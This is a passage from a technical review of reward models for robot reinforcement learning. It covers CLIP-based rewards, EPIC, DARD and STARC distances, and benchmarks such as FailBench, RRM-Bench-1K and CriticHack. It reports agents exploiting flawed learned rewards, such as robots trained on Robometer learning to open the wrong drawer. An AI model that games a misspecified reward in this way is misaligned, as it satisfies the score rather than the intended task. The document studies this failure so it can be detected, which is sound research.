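Suppose that half of the images show the goal and that all the scores together have a standard deviation of 0.02. If goal images score 0.02 higher on average, ρ is 0.5 × 0.02/0.02 = 0.5, and D is √0.25 = 0.50. If the gap is only 0.004, ρ is 0.1 and D is √0.45 = 0.67, close to the 0.71 of a useless score. Two further columns translate these distances into more familiar terms, assuming that both histograms are bell-shaped and equally wide:

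| Gap between means | ρ | D | A random goal image outscores a random non-goal image | Non-goal images above the median goal image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 79% | 12% |
| 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 56% | 42% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 50% | 50% |

Even in the first row, one non-goal image in eight beats the typical goal image.

The distance D depends on the mix of images as well as on the model. If only a tenth of the images showed the goal and the two histograms stayed the same as in the first row, ρ would fall to 0.33 and D would rise to 0.58. Distances are therefore comparable only between models or sentences tested on the same images. The number of images matters too. With 100 independent images, chance gives correlations of around 0.1 in either direction, so the second row would be indistinguishable from a useless score. A thousand independent images would be enough to tell them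 apart, but neighbouring frames from one rollout are so alike that a thousand of them are equivalent to far fewer independent images.

A reward with a low EPIC distance D can still be hard to learn from. A score of 1 for goal images and 0 for all others has a perfect D of 0, but an agent that starts far away can learn nothing from it until it reaches the goal by luck. A score that gives goal images 1 and spreads the others evenly between 0 and 1 by their closeness to the goal would guide the agent along the way. Its D is 0.34 when half of the images show the goal, even though it ranks every goal image above every other image. The landscape plot shows whether a score gives this guidance, which EPIC distance does not measure here.

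### How the labelled images are made

Rocamonde and colleagues (2023) took their labelled humanoid images from an agent that had already been trained. They chose the run with the highest reward under their largest CLIP model, recorded rollouts from every policy saved during that run, and pooled the frames. One author then labelled each frame as kneeling or not, by the same criteria used to judge the final agents. The labels helped explain why some CLIP models made better rewards than others, since EPIC distance fell as the models grew. But because the images required a trained agent, this test could not reveal a poor reward before training. For CartPole and MountainCar, the researchers sampled states evenly across the range, which requires no agent.

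The origin of the frames may also have affected the comparison between models, because they show states that an agent reached while optimizing the largest model's reward. If only a smaller model overrates a particular wrong pose, that pose might never appear in the frames, and the smaller model would then look better than it is.

Labelling can be difficult. To test *RoboJev*, a model that judges whether a robot has succeeded, one person labelled 200 robot videos from public datasets. Chen (2026) reports that 65 were too ambiguous to count as a success or a failure. He computed accuracy on the other 135 and did not check whether a second person would have agreed with the labels. Leaving out unclear cases is reasonable, but an agent will pass through many of them, and accuracy on clear images is weak evidence of how they will be scored. Written criteria like those for the humanoid poses help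 with labelling.

The labelled images should also use the same simulator, camera and colours as the agent's training. Chen's model gave a successful run a higher probability than a failed one 99.3% of the time on new recordings of a robot from its training data, but 89.0% of the time on recordings from laboratories and robots that were not in its robot training data.

In a simulator, a programmer can produce goal images without an agent by putting the body and the objects into any state directly. For a placement task, the programmer sets the coordinates of the mug so that it rests on the table, under it or beside it. For a pose, the programmer sets the joint angles by hand and renders the result. The programmer already knows what each image shows, so the images don't need to be labelled separately.

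Posed images also let researchers compare a failed agent's scores with the score of the goal, even if no agent has ever reached the pose. This helps to show whether the reward fails to score the goal above other poses or the agent can't learn the task.

### Arms crossed against standing

The humanoid's failure to cross its arms is a good case for this method, because its cause is still uncertain. A direct test could run as follows:

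1. Create 100 standing bodies with small random differences in the legs, the lean of the torso and the direction they face.
2. Render each body four times, with its arms hanging, crossed, in front of the chest with the hands just touching, and with the hands on the hips.
3. Score all 400 images with the original sentence, "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed".
4. For each body, compare the crossed version with the other three.

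If crossed arms score higher than hanging arms for only about half of the bodies, the reward doesn't distinguish the two poses, and a better learning algorithm would not help. If crossed arms score higher than hanging arms but lower than touching hands, an agent would learn to touch its hands together instead of crossing its arms. If crossed arms score higher in all three comparisons, CLIP ranks the pose correctly and something else caused the 0%.

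The size of the difference also matters. Suppose crossing the arms adds 0.002 to the score, while leaning slightly forward adds 0.01. The agent gains five times as much by leaning, and may learn to lean without crossing its arms. Comparing the average gain from crossing with the spread of scores among the 100 bodies shows whether the arms have a major or minor influence on the reward.

Researchers can use the same images to test fixes to the reward. Once CLIP has embedded the images, trying another sentence or another strength of goal-baseline regularization only requires recomputing the reward, without new renderings or human raters. They could test the more specific baseline "a humanoid robot standing up" this way.

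Posing the simulated body also helps test whether it can perform the task. If the forearms can't cross at any permitted joint angles without passing through each other or the chest, the task is impossible, and failing it is not evidence about CLIP. The joints may allow a pose that the body can't hold, so the programmer should also run the physics with the motors holding the joints in place. This second check matters more for standing on one leg. If the posed image scores highly but the body topples whatever the motors do, that would support the suspicion that the round feet cause the failure. A fall under one simple motor setting would not support it, because a trained policy could continually correct its balance.

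The choice of non-goal images can ruin the test. Random actions are an easy way to get them, but a humanoid that acts at random soon falls over. Suppose that crossed arms and hanging arms both score 0.30 and a fallen body scores 0.27. If half of the images show crossed arms, a quarter hanging arms and a quarter fallen bodies, the mean gap is 0.015, the standard deviation is 0.013, and D is 0.46. That is better than the 0.50 of the first worked example, although this score only separates standing bodies from fallen ones and can't detect crossed arms at all. Computing D again with only standing bodies would reveal the problem, because every score would then be the same.

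### States missing from the sample

Hand-made images cover the states that a programmer thought of, and an agent may find others. Gleave and colleagues built a reward to show how badly this can go. In their maze task, a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Their "Mirage" reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal itself. They computed the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward on three samples of states:

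| Source of the states | EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 |
| An expert that goes straight to the goal | 0.00005 |
| A mixture of both | 0.397 |

Agents trained on Mirage failed, with an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Another reward, learned from examples, had a distance of 0.036 on the random sample but produced agents almost as good as those trained on the true reward. Anyone comparing the two only on random states would have picked Mirage. The mixture worked because the expert's moves carried the point around the wall and the random moves then took it away from the direct path.

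Mirage is a deliberately extreme case. For the four reward models that Gleave and colleagues trained by ordinary methods, the distance changed by less than a factor of two between the samples, and their ranking stayed the same. A CLIP reward could plausibly behave more like Mirage, because nobody fitted it to the simulator and it can give high scores in unexpected places.

Even if the sample includes the bad state, the average may not reveal it. Suppose 1,000 images match the first worked example, with goal images scoring 0.31 on average and the others 0.29. If one of the 500 non-goal images, perhaps of a humanoid folded over backwards, scores 0.40, D only moves from 0.50 to 0.51. But an agent that discovers the pose earns 0.40 at every step instead of about 0.31 for doing the task, so it could learn the pose instead. The image would be at the top of the sorted list of non-goal images, so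 the list is worth reading even when D looks good.

Gleave and colleagues do prove that a small distance limits the damage. For an environment with finitely many states and actions, an agent that follows the best policy for the tested reward loses at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

of the true return. Here ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K is the largest factor by which the best policy for either reward makes some transition more often than the sample contains it. The guarantee disappears if either policy makes a transition that the sample leaves out.

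The formula is also too loose to use with the distances in the worked examples. With a true reward of 0 or 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ) in total. K is never below 1, and ‖R‖ is at least about 0.7 if half of the sample shows the goal, so the formula gives a lower limit than this only when D is below about 0.09. A distance of 0.50 can help to rank two rewards but doesn't guarantee anything about either.

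### Dynamics-aware distances and STARC

Two later measures account for how the environment moves. EPIC's standardization step pairs states at random, including physically impossible transitions such as going from lying flat to standing in a single step. Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), a 2022 measure, uses only transitions that the environment allows. For a reward that depends only on the state reached, its formula reduces to the reward of the new state minus the average reward after a random action from the old one. DARD therefore compares how two rewards score a single move. With labels of 0 and 1, that difference is zero almost everywhere except at the boundary between goal and non-goal states, so most of the images would contribute little.

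Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that loss should be measured as a share of the difference between the best and worst returns that any policy can achieve, and that neither EPIC nor DARD bounds this quantity. A reward can have a large size ‖R‖ even if all policies earn nearly the same return, and EPIC's guarantee then allows a very large loss by this measure. They prove that a family of metrics, called STARC metrics, bounds the loss from above and below. A STARC metric is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

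One version works as follows. Fix a simple policy, such as acting at random, and let V(s) be the total future reward it can expect from state s. Replace the reward with

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

where S′ is the state that follows action a. This measures how much better the action is than what the random policy would do on average. Then scale the result to a standard size and measure the distance between the two rewards.

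Skalse and colleagues tested how well each distance measure predicted the loss from optimising the wrong reward, using 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation was 0.856 for this version of STARC, moderately higher than the 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

Estimating V for a CLIP reward takes many random rollouts, with a CLIP score and a true reward for every frame, so a programmer needs code that recognises the goal rather than a few hundred hand-labelled images. Random actions will also almost never reach a pose such as the lotus position, and if none do, the true reward is zero throughout and there is nothing to compare the CLIP reward with. The estimates can also be hard to interpret. In a simulated arm-reaching task, Skalse and colleagues got a distance of about 0.90 for two exactly equivalent rewards and about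 1.71 for two exact opposites. The order was right, but the first distance should have been zero, an error they attributed to sampling noise. EPIC distance remains the more practical choice for goal poses that only a person can recognise, provided the images include near misses.

### Rewording the task sentence

Each of these tests uses a single wording, and a paraphrase may give a different result. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for generative vision-language models that estimate a robot's progress. They paired 2,390 recordings of real robots with 21,673 paraphrases of the instructions, about nine per recording. Some paraphrases change individual words, while others change the grammar or how the instruction describes the action and its goal. Rewording alone could change the result for the same recording from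 failure to success. The effect grew as the wording moved further from the original, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. Models trained specifically to score robot recordings were considerably more consistent.

The test is slightly different for a CLIP reward: the ranking of the images should stay the same, but the scores can change. It takes very little time to write ten versions of the task sentence and compute D for each on the same set of images. If D is about 0.50 for all ten, the wording hardly matters. If it ranges from 0.45 to 0.70, the result from any single sentence is partly luck, and a failed run with one prompt is poor evidence that CLIP can't recognise the pose.

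The same method can test the effect of rendering. *GridWM-Judge* reports that model judges' verdicts also change with harmless differences in how a scene looks, so it makes sense to render the posed bodies in two or three colour schemes and compare the rankings.

The best of ten sentences will look good partly because it happens to suit the images in the set, especially if there are only a few dozen. Choosing the sentence on half of the bodies and recomputing D on the other half gives a fairer estimate. All the renderings of one body have to stay in the same half, since otherwise the second half contains near-copies of the images used to choose the sentence.

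## Larger and newer models

Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger and more capable models to overcome most of the limitations they found in CLIP, and this has partly happened. Recent generative vision-language models can tell left from right in simple photographs almost perfectly. But when they evaluate robots, they still often count an object in the wrong place as progress, and they miss most of the moments when a robot moves further from completing its task. It is less clear whether they can recognise crossed arms, because two of the broadest robot benchmarks of 2026 contain no humanoids.

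### The model-size experiment

The expectation rested partly on an experiment in which Rocamonde and colleagues trained humanoids to kneel, using four CLIP models of increasing size and two seeds for each. The success rate was 0% with RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, and 100% with ViT-bigG-14, the largest.

Reward quality improved steadily with model size, without such a jump. EPIC distance, which measures how much the CLIP scores disagree with human labels, fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. A steady improvement can still change behaviour suddenly, because an agent seeks the highest-scoring pose it can find. If crouching scored 0.300 with every model, while kneeling scored 0.285, 0.292, 0.299 and 0.306 with successively larger models, only the largest would rank kneeling above crouching. The rating rule also makes the change in success rate more abrupt, since a humanoid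 that kneels for 40% of every rollout has a success rate of 0%.

Goal-baseline regularization lowered the EPIC distance at every model size and helped the small models most. But a lower distance alone doesn't make a small model good enough for training. ViT-H-14 had a lower distance than the two smaller models, and the humanoid still learned nothing from its rewards.

The experiment is weak evidence about CLIP's failures because kneeling isn't one of them. Training with ViT-bigG-14 worked for kneeling but also produced the 0% for crossed arms, and there was no larger public CLIP model to try. The four models also differ in architecture and training data, since RN50 is one of OpenAI's original models and uses an older kind of network, whereas the other three are transformers that the OpenCLIP project trained on a different collection of web images. On spatial relations, model size made no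 visible difference in What'sUp or the CLEVR test. A larger CLIP model may therefore recognise a whole-body pose more reliably without judging where objects are any better.

### From similarity scores to answers

Researchers have since changed the kind of model as well as its size. The standard CLIP score uses one embedding for the whole image, whereas a generative vision-language model such as LLaVA keeps one for each patch. A small network converts these embeddings into inputs for a language model, which processes them together with the words of the question. The language model can therefore relate the patches that show the mug to those that show the table. Many of these models also accept several frames, so they can compare the start of an attempt with its end.

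Most robot reward models are generative models trained on recordings of robots, including failed and half-finished attempts. In their survey of 114 methods, Liang and colleagues point out that such models differ in what they predict. Some predict whether the task is done, others how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, or how many seconds remain.

The image encoder inside a generative model is often CLIP or a close relative, so CLIP's weaknesses might carry over. In *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the CLIP encoder in LLaVA while keeping the same language model and training procedure. The replacements were SigLIP and SigLIP2, which, like CLIP, learned mainly by matching images with text, and AIMv2, which learned by generating image patches and text, a task that depends more on representing what is where.

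Four of their benchmarks are most relevant here. In VSR, a model judges whether a statement about the relation between two objects in a photograph is true, so guessing is right about 50% of the time. CV-Bench 2D covers relative positions and counting, TopViewRS uses views of rooms from above, and CountBenchQA tests only counting.

| Model | VSR | CV-Bench 2D | TopViewRS | CountBenchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
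| LLaVA with CLIP | 55.8% | 49.0% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| LLaVA with SigLIP | 54.9% | 41.2% | 34.9% | 58.1% |
| LLaVA with SigLIP2 | 52.7% | 44.2% | 37.1% | 53.2% |
| LLaVA with AIMv2 | 56.2% | 46.6% | 33.9% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 89.1% | 75.4% | 45.6% | 89.1% |

Alam and colleagues conclude that the choice of encoder strongly affects spatial performance and that CLIP-style encoders are part of the problem. Their results support this for counting but hardly for position. The CLIP version beats all three replacements on CV-Bench 2D and TopViewRS, and all four versions score close to chance on VSR.

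They also tried a position encoding that gives the language model each patch's row and column, rather than just its place in a single sequence. With the CLIP encoder, this raised the VSR score slightly, to 57.2%, but lowered the TopViewRS score to 28.3%. The model's errors evidently did not come from a lack of information about patch positions.

Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model of about the same size, scores 33 percentage points higher on VSR than LLaVA with CLIP. It has a different encoder, has different training data and handles image size differently, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most. Alam and colleagues trained their versions only on 256-pixel-square images and say they still need to test the effect of resolution. The result does show that a model of this size can judge spatial relations well, and that a new encoder was not enough to bring LLaVA to the same level.

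Together with the 99.4% that Qwen3.6-27B scored on the table-and-chair photographs of What'sUp, this is strong evidence that newer generative models have largely overcome CLIP's trouble with left and right, at least for two objects in a clear photograph. Recordings of robots are harder because the objects are smaller, the robot's arm can block the view, and the model has to work out which relation matters.

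### Grading finished attempts

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 recordings of real robots. Each model graded the recordings from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and a person had checked the correct grade for each recording. The paper reports the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between a model's grade and the correct one. A model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2 if all five grades were equally common.

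Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics, came eleventh with an error of 0.91. The general-purpose GPT-5 mini did better, at 0.69. Accuracy also varied widely with the source of the recordings. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.37 on one set of pick-and-place tasks but 1.49 on a set in which the robot pushes and turns objects without grasping them. A model with a good average may therefore still be inaccurate on a new robot or a new kind of task.

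The larger of two models that Lee and colleagues trained had the lowest error, 0.67. Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures by cutting some videos short and giving others a new instruction that the robot had not carried out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might be given the instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. This forces the model to compare the instruction with the picture in a way that CLIP's web captions rarely did.

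Without these artificial failures, the error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45. But they had made most of the test failures by the same method, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the method. In recordings from RoboArena, a project that compares robot policies, the failures happened naturally. There the error was 0.81 with the artificial failures and 0.80 without them.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well this kind of skill transfers. Its 2,197 robot attempts come from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated, and about three quarters of the failures happened naturally. Thirteen models judged whether each attempt had succeeded. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.50.

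The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and Gemma-4-31B-it scored 0.75. The larger RoboReward model scored 0.62, lower than the 0.68 of the general-purpose model Lee and colleagues had started from. All five detectors trained on robot failures scored below their starting models, though two did so by a negligible amount. Kamath and colleagues' fine-tuning of CLIP on prepositions had transferred just as poorly.

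The models' performance depended heavily on what the camera had to show. On recordings of assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part sits fully in its socket, no model exceeded 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues reviewed some of the errors by hand and found that models usually detected when the robot handled the wrong object, but often missed a slipped grasp or a gripper that had closed on nothing. They did not count these cases systematically.

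The detail that shows whether an attempt succeeded may occupy only a few dozen pixels, like the peg that Zhang and colleagues had CLIP score. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore tried cropping. Gemini 3 Flash first received four frames and the instruction, and marked the region that would show the outcome. It then judged the attempt from the cropped video. Cropping raised balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 wrong answers but making 160 right ones wrong. The gain was almost 11 percentage points in one of the simulated sources, which shows small objects in a wide workspace. It was only two points on assembly, so small size is not the whole problem there. A model may also need to judge contact, which can be hard to see at any magnification.

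*FailBench* also describes a bias towards predicting success when the evidence is ambiguous. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl. Gemma classified the attempt as a success, and its written reasoning described the apple as clearly inside the bowl. In another, grapes appear to be in the gripper from one camera, but two others show them still on the table. Gemma again classified the attempt as a success.

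The evidence for a general bias is weak. It comes from an informal reading of one model's reasoning, and Navasardyan and colleagues don't claim statistical support for it. Two of the specialised detectors had the opposite fault and answered "failure" almost regardless of the video. Still, the direction of a model's errors matters, because rewarding failures can do more harm than missing successes. Balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors. A model that accepts every real success and 46% of the failures has a balanced accuracy of 0.77, and so does one that rejects every failure and 46% of the successes.

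### Following progress during an attempt

A final judgment alone is often too little for an agent that needs guidance during an attempt. The 1,117 videos that Liang and colleagues use for their contrasts form a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, which tests both the final judgment and how the score changes during an attempt. The videos show five kinds of robot carrying out 52 tasks, with up to three cameras recording each attempt. Annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid a step, and a program converted these marks into a progress score for every second.

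The study covers 27 evaluators. Nineteen are specialised robot reward models, and seven are general-purpose generative models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The remaining evaluator, Jev 1.14, outputs probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

Final scores were quite useful for identifying the most complete attempt. In 28 tasks, Liang and colleagues checked whether the attempt with the highest final score was also the most complete. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it was in 85% of cases, compared with 44% for a random choice. The four best results for rank agreement between final scores and actual completion, where 0 means no agreement, were 0.70 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.65 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.63 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.60 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

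The scores were also useful for filtering attempts. When the researchers kept only the tenth of attempts with the highest final scores from each model, 100% of the attempts were fully complete for Robometer, a specialised model, 93% for RoboReward and 87% for GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 47% for a random selection.

Scores during an attempt were much less reliable. Liang and colleagues tested them on 17,381 one-second steps in which the true progress changed. Progress rose in about nine out of ten steps and fell in the other 1,702. The researchers prompted the general-purpose models in two formats. In the pair format, the model received two images taken a second apart and decided whether the later one was closer to the goal. In the sequence format, it received the whole video at one frame per second and scored each frame from 0 to 100.

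| Model | Format | Falls it detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Pair | 35.5% | 32.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Sequence | 24.4% | 73.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Pair | 33.1% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sequence | 23.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Pair | 38.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sequence | 19.6% | 68.8% |

When given pairs, the models detected about a third of the falls, and most of their alarms were false. When given the whole video, they missed at least three quarters of the falls, but most of their alarms were correct. Anyone who uses such a model as a reward therefore has to choose between more false alarms and more missed falls, and the reward depends on the wording and format of the question as well as on the model.

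The figures probably understate the models' performance somewhat. About half of the falls occur when an attempt at a step fails. The program gives credit during the attempt and withdraws it at the failure. An evaluator that gives no credit until the step is complete has nothing to withdraw, but the test counts this as a miss. Drops and failed releases are a fairer test because something has visibly gone wrong. In the sequence format, the seven general-purpose models detected 12% to 39% of these. GPT-6.1 Sol also ran at a low reasoning setting and the other two models in the table at a medium one, so higher settings might give better results.

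RoboReward was one of the best filters, but its score stayed the same in 73% of the steps, and it detected only 4% of the falls. Its five grades are too coarse to register most changes. A robot learning from this score would get feedback at the end on whether it had done well, but little indication of which action had helped.

### Wrong baskets and hidden views

RRM-Bench-1K groups the four contrasts described earlier into sets of videos called contrast suites. The table gives the F1 score for falls in each suite. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of falls detected and the share of alarms that were correct, so a perfect evaluator scores 1. All three models used the sequence format.

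| Suite | What the videos show | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The right motion without its effect | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | A wrong object, destination or order | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Persistence/Reversal | A completed step that the robot later undoes | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Visibility | Views that hide part of the evidence | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

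Wrong objects and destinations were clearly the hardest to detect. The benchmark contains 54 falls that follow a placement in the wrong spot. The general-purpose models detected 4% to 35% of them in the pair format and at most 6% in the sequence format. None did noticeably better than if it had predicted the same number of falls at random moments. In one video recorded from the robot's wrist, the robot releases a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5 raises its score to full progress.

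Liang and colleagues attribute this to how each error looks. A dropped object looks like a setback under any instruction, but an object placed carefully in the wrong place looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction. Specialised models, most clearly Robometer, responded to wrong placements more often, but none detected more than half of them.

The models can probably recognise the arrangement in many of these cases, since recent ones do well when asked about position directly. If so, they fail because they don't check the arrangement unless asked, and a more specific question might help. A programmer could ask which basket the product is in, rather than how complete the task is, and compare the answer with the instruction in code. The benchmark used the same general prompt for every task, so it doesn't show how much this would help.

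Motion without effect causes a milder version of the same problem. In one video, the robot makes a watering movement but no water reaches the plant. Six of the nine evaluators in the example, including Claude Opus 5.5, kept or raised their scores afterwards. More generally, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash predicted progress more often when the robot had completed an action that had no effect than when nothing had happened, by 9 to 10 percentage points in the pair format.

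Detection was better when the robot undid something it had already achieved. Robometer detected 55% of these cases, and one version of Robo-Dopamine, another specialised model, detected 68%. However, the cases come from only seven attempts, so a few unusual videos could account for much of the result.

Nearly every evaluator did worse when the camera angle hid part of the evidence than when it showed the same moments clearly. None could report that the view was insufficient, because the specialised models always return a score and the prompts for the general-purpose models required one. This is a fault in how people use the models, not necessarily in the models. A prompt that allowed the answer "cannot tell" would test whether they can detect that the outcome is hidden.

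Their behaviour on 22 videos that show no evidence about the task gives a hint. In the pair format, six of the seven general-purpose models still predicted progress in at least 55% of the steps. In the sequence format, they kept their scores almost constant, which is sensible when nothing relevant is visible, but the test counted this as an error because the task was progressing out of view.

More cameras can help. Liang and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol in the pair format on attempts with three synchronized views. Its F1 score for falls was 0.35 with one view and 0.51 with all three. The single view was often from a wrist camera, so a well-placed fixed camera might have provided some of the same benefit.

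### Which of CLIP's failures remain

Larger models still do better in some comparisons. In *FailBench*, the versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.53, 0.65 and 0.69. Among the specialised models in RRM-Bench-1K, however, the larger version of a series scored at most 0.03 higher than the smaller one on the average of F1 for rises and falls, possibly because both versions learned from the same recordings, which contain too few natural failures. Liang and colleagues likewise attribute the remaining gaps to training data, prompts and missing views rather than to scale alone.

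Recent generative models fail differently from CLIP on spatial relations. A CLIP reward gives nearly the same score to a mug on a table and a mug under it. A recent generative model can usually distinguish the two if asked, but may not check which one the instruction called for. Either model can therefore reward a robot for the wrong arrangement. Fixing CLIP requires a new way of computing its score, while a generative model may only need a better prompt.

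Simulated images are less of an obstacle for newer models than they were for CLIP. In *FailBench*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.76 on real recordings and 0.77 on simulated ones, and the 13 models ranked almost identically on both. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. The simulators also render solid robots and objects in three dimensions, whereas MountainCar represents a hill as a single curved line. Models may be less reliable on more abstract scenes, because *GridWM-Judge* reports sensitivity to harmless changes in appearance.

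Body poses are the least tested failure mode. *FailBench* and RRM-Bench-1K both show robot arms at work, so neither tests whether a newer model can distinguish crossed arms from hanging ones. The poor results on assembly suggest that fine physical detail remains difficult, but they may not carry over to poses, because a forearm is much larger in the image than the gap between a peg and its hole. The test with 400 posed images described earlier would work just as well on a generative model. It would take less than 15 minutes at about two seconds per image, the time Zhang and colleagues give for a model that describes frames in words.

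That speed is a problem for training. The humanoid needed 10 million frames, which a single copy of such a model would take more than 230 days to judge. Judging each 100-step rollout once would cut the number of calls to 100,000, which would take a little over two days at the same speed, although a video takes longer to process than a single image. The newer models are also best at judging whole attempts. However, the agent would get only one number for 100 actions and have to discover which of them mattered.

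## Testing the reward on the starting policy's behaviour

Tests on labelled images can miss mistakes in a reward, and those mistakes matter because training moves the agent towards whatever the reward scores highly.

One way to catch such mistakes is to score rollouts of the starting policy and compare the average rewards of its different outcomes. The policy must already be able to do something, but it doesn't need any training on the reward being tested. In robot experiments, this comparison correctly predicted whether training would make the robot act on the wrong object more often.

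### Low error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, examine when a low error on test data guarantees a good policy. They measure the harm as regret, which compares a policy's true return J(π) with the best and worst returns that any policy can achieve:

regret = (J_max − J(π)) / (J_max − J_min)

Regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. A reward model has an error-regret mismatch if its average error on the data is low but the policy that maximizes its reward has high regret.

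The same thing happens in the earlier example of a humanoid folded over backwards. A single overrated pose barely changes the average, but an agent gets the most reward by holding it.

Choosing the test data more carefully may not be enough. If more than 100 bad policies each visit a separate set of states, at least one policy's states must make up less than 1% of any dataset. A reward model can overrate those states and still have an average error of about 1%, so an error that low can't guarantee low regret, whatever the dataset.

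A small enough error guarantees low regret, but the error must be smaller when the rarest combination of state and action in the data is less probable. With a million equally common combinations, keeping regret below 0.1 would require an average error below about 0.00000007 of the reward's range. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems remain when training penalizes the agent for moving away from its starting policy.

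In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri notes that its analysis is worst-case. The proofs show that a harmful reward model with a low error can exist, not that ordinary training is likely to produce one. A reward can also be wrong on behaviour that is common from the start, not only in rare states.

### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot arm that has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. A rollout is a success if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. An unsuccessful rollout is a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The rest are other failures, most of which make little progress. These labels come from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward model never receives.

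The starting policy had learned from demonstrations. It is a diffusion policy, a network that produces short sequences of actions by removing noise from random numbers. It succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

The researchers then trained this policy by reinforcement learning, using Robometer as the reward model. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built Robometer from the generative vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B and trained it on more than a million recordings, mostly of robots. For each rollout, Robometer received eight frames and the instruction, and its estimated probability of success was the reward. As a control, other runs used a ground-truth reward, the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer was open.

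| Reward | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Robometer's own training recipe | 3 | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Every run with a learned reward increased both successes and wrong-object failures. The 1.6-point rise under the ground-truth reward is within its 3.6-point margin of error. The starting policy, training algorithm and number of rollouts were the same in every run, so the learned rewards caused the difference.

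During Robometer training, the success rate rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of rollouts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, from 14% to 25%. Anyone who watched only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer openings.

Robometer's training recipe rewards estimated progress at every step and treats the task as finished once the probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer rollouts, 89% of failures involving the wrong object passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes. A robot trained this way can receive its final reward for opening the wrong drawer.

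Luo and colleagues repeated the Robometer training from a second starting policy and compared rollouts with the same random seed before and after training. Of the rollouts that had initially failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 changed the other way. The main effect of training was to replace the other failures with rollouts that opened a drawer, either the correct one or the wrong one.

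The behaviour carried over to a physical robot, a Franka Research 3 arm in front of a matching cabinet. In 120 trials per condition, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time and succeeded 10.8% of the time. The policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time and succeeded 17.5% of the time, while those trained on the ground-truth reward did so 10.0% and 20.0% of the time, respectively. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer rates between the two trained groups has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. All the training took place in simulation, so the trials don't show what training on real camera images would do.

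### Why Robometer scored the wrong drawer highly

Robometer's scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues rescored stored rollouts with the instruction "pick up the cup", almost every score fell sharply. But with "open the top drawer", rollouts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top one averaged 0.60.

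This is surprising because Liang and colleagues trained Robometer to predict zero progress when a video was paired with an instruction from another video. They also found that RoboReward often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object. In their own test on a physical robot, training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward.

The choice of wrong instructions probably explains the gap. They came from the whole dataset, so most described a visibly different task, and Robometer rarely had to distinguish between two drawers in the same cabinet. CLIP's training puts little weight on prepositions for much the same reason. Luo and colleagues recommend adding recordings of the same action performed on another object in the scene.

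### How the average hid the fault

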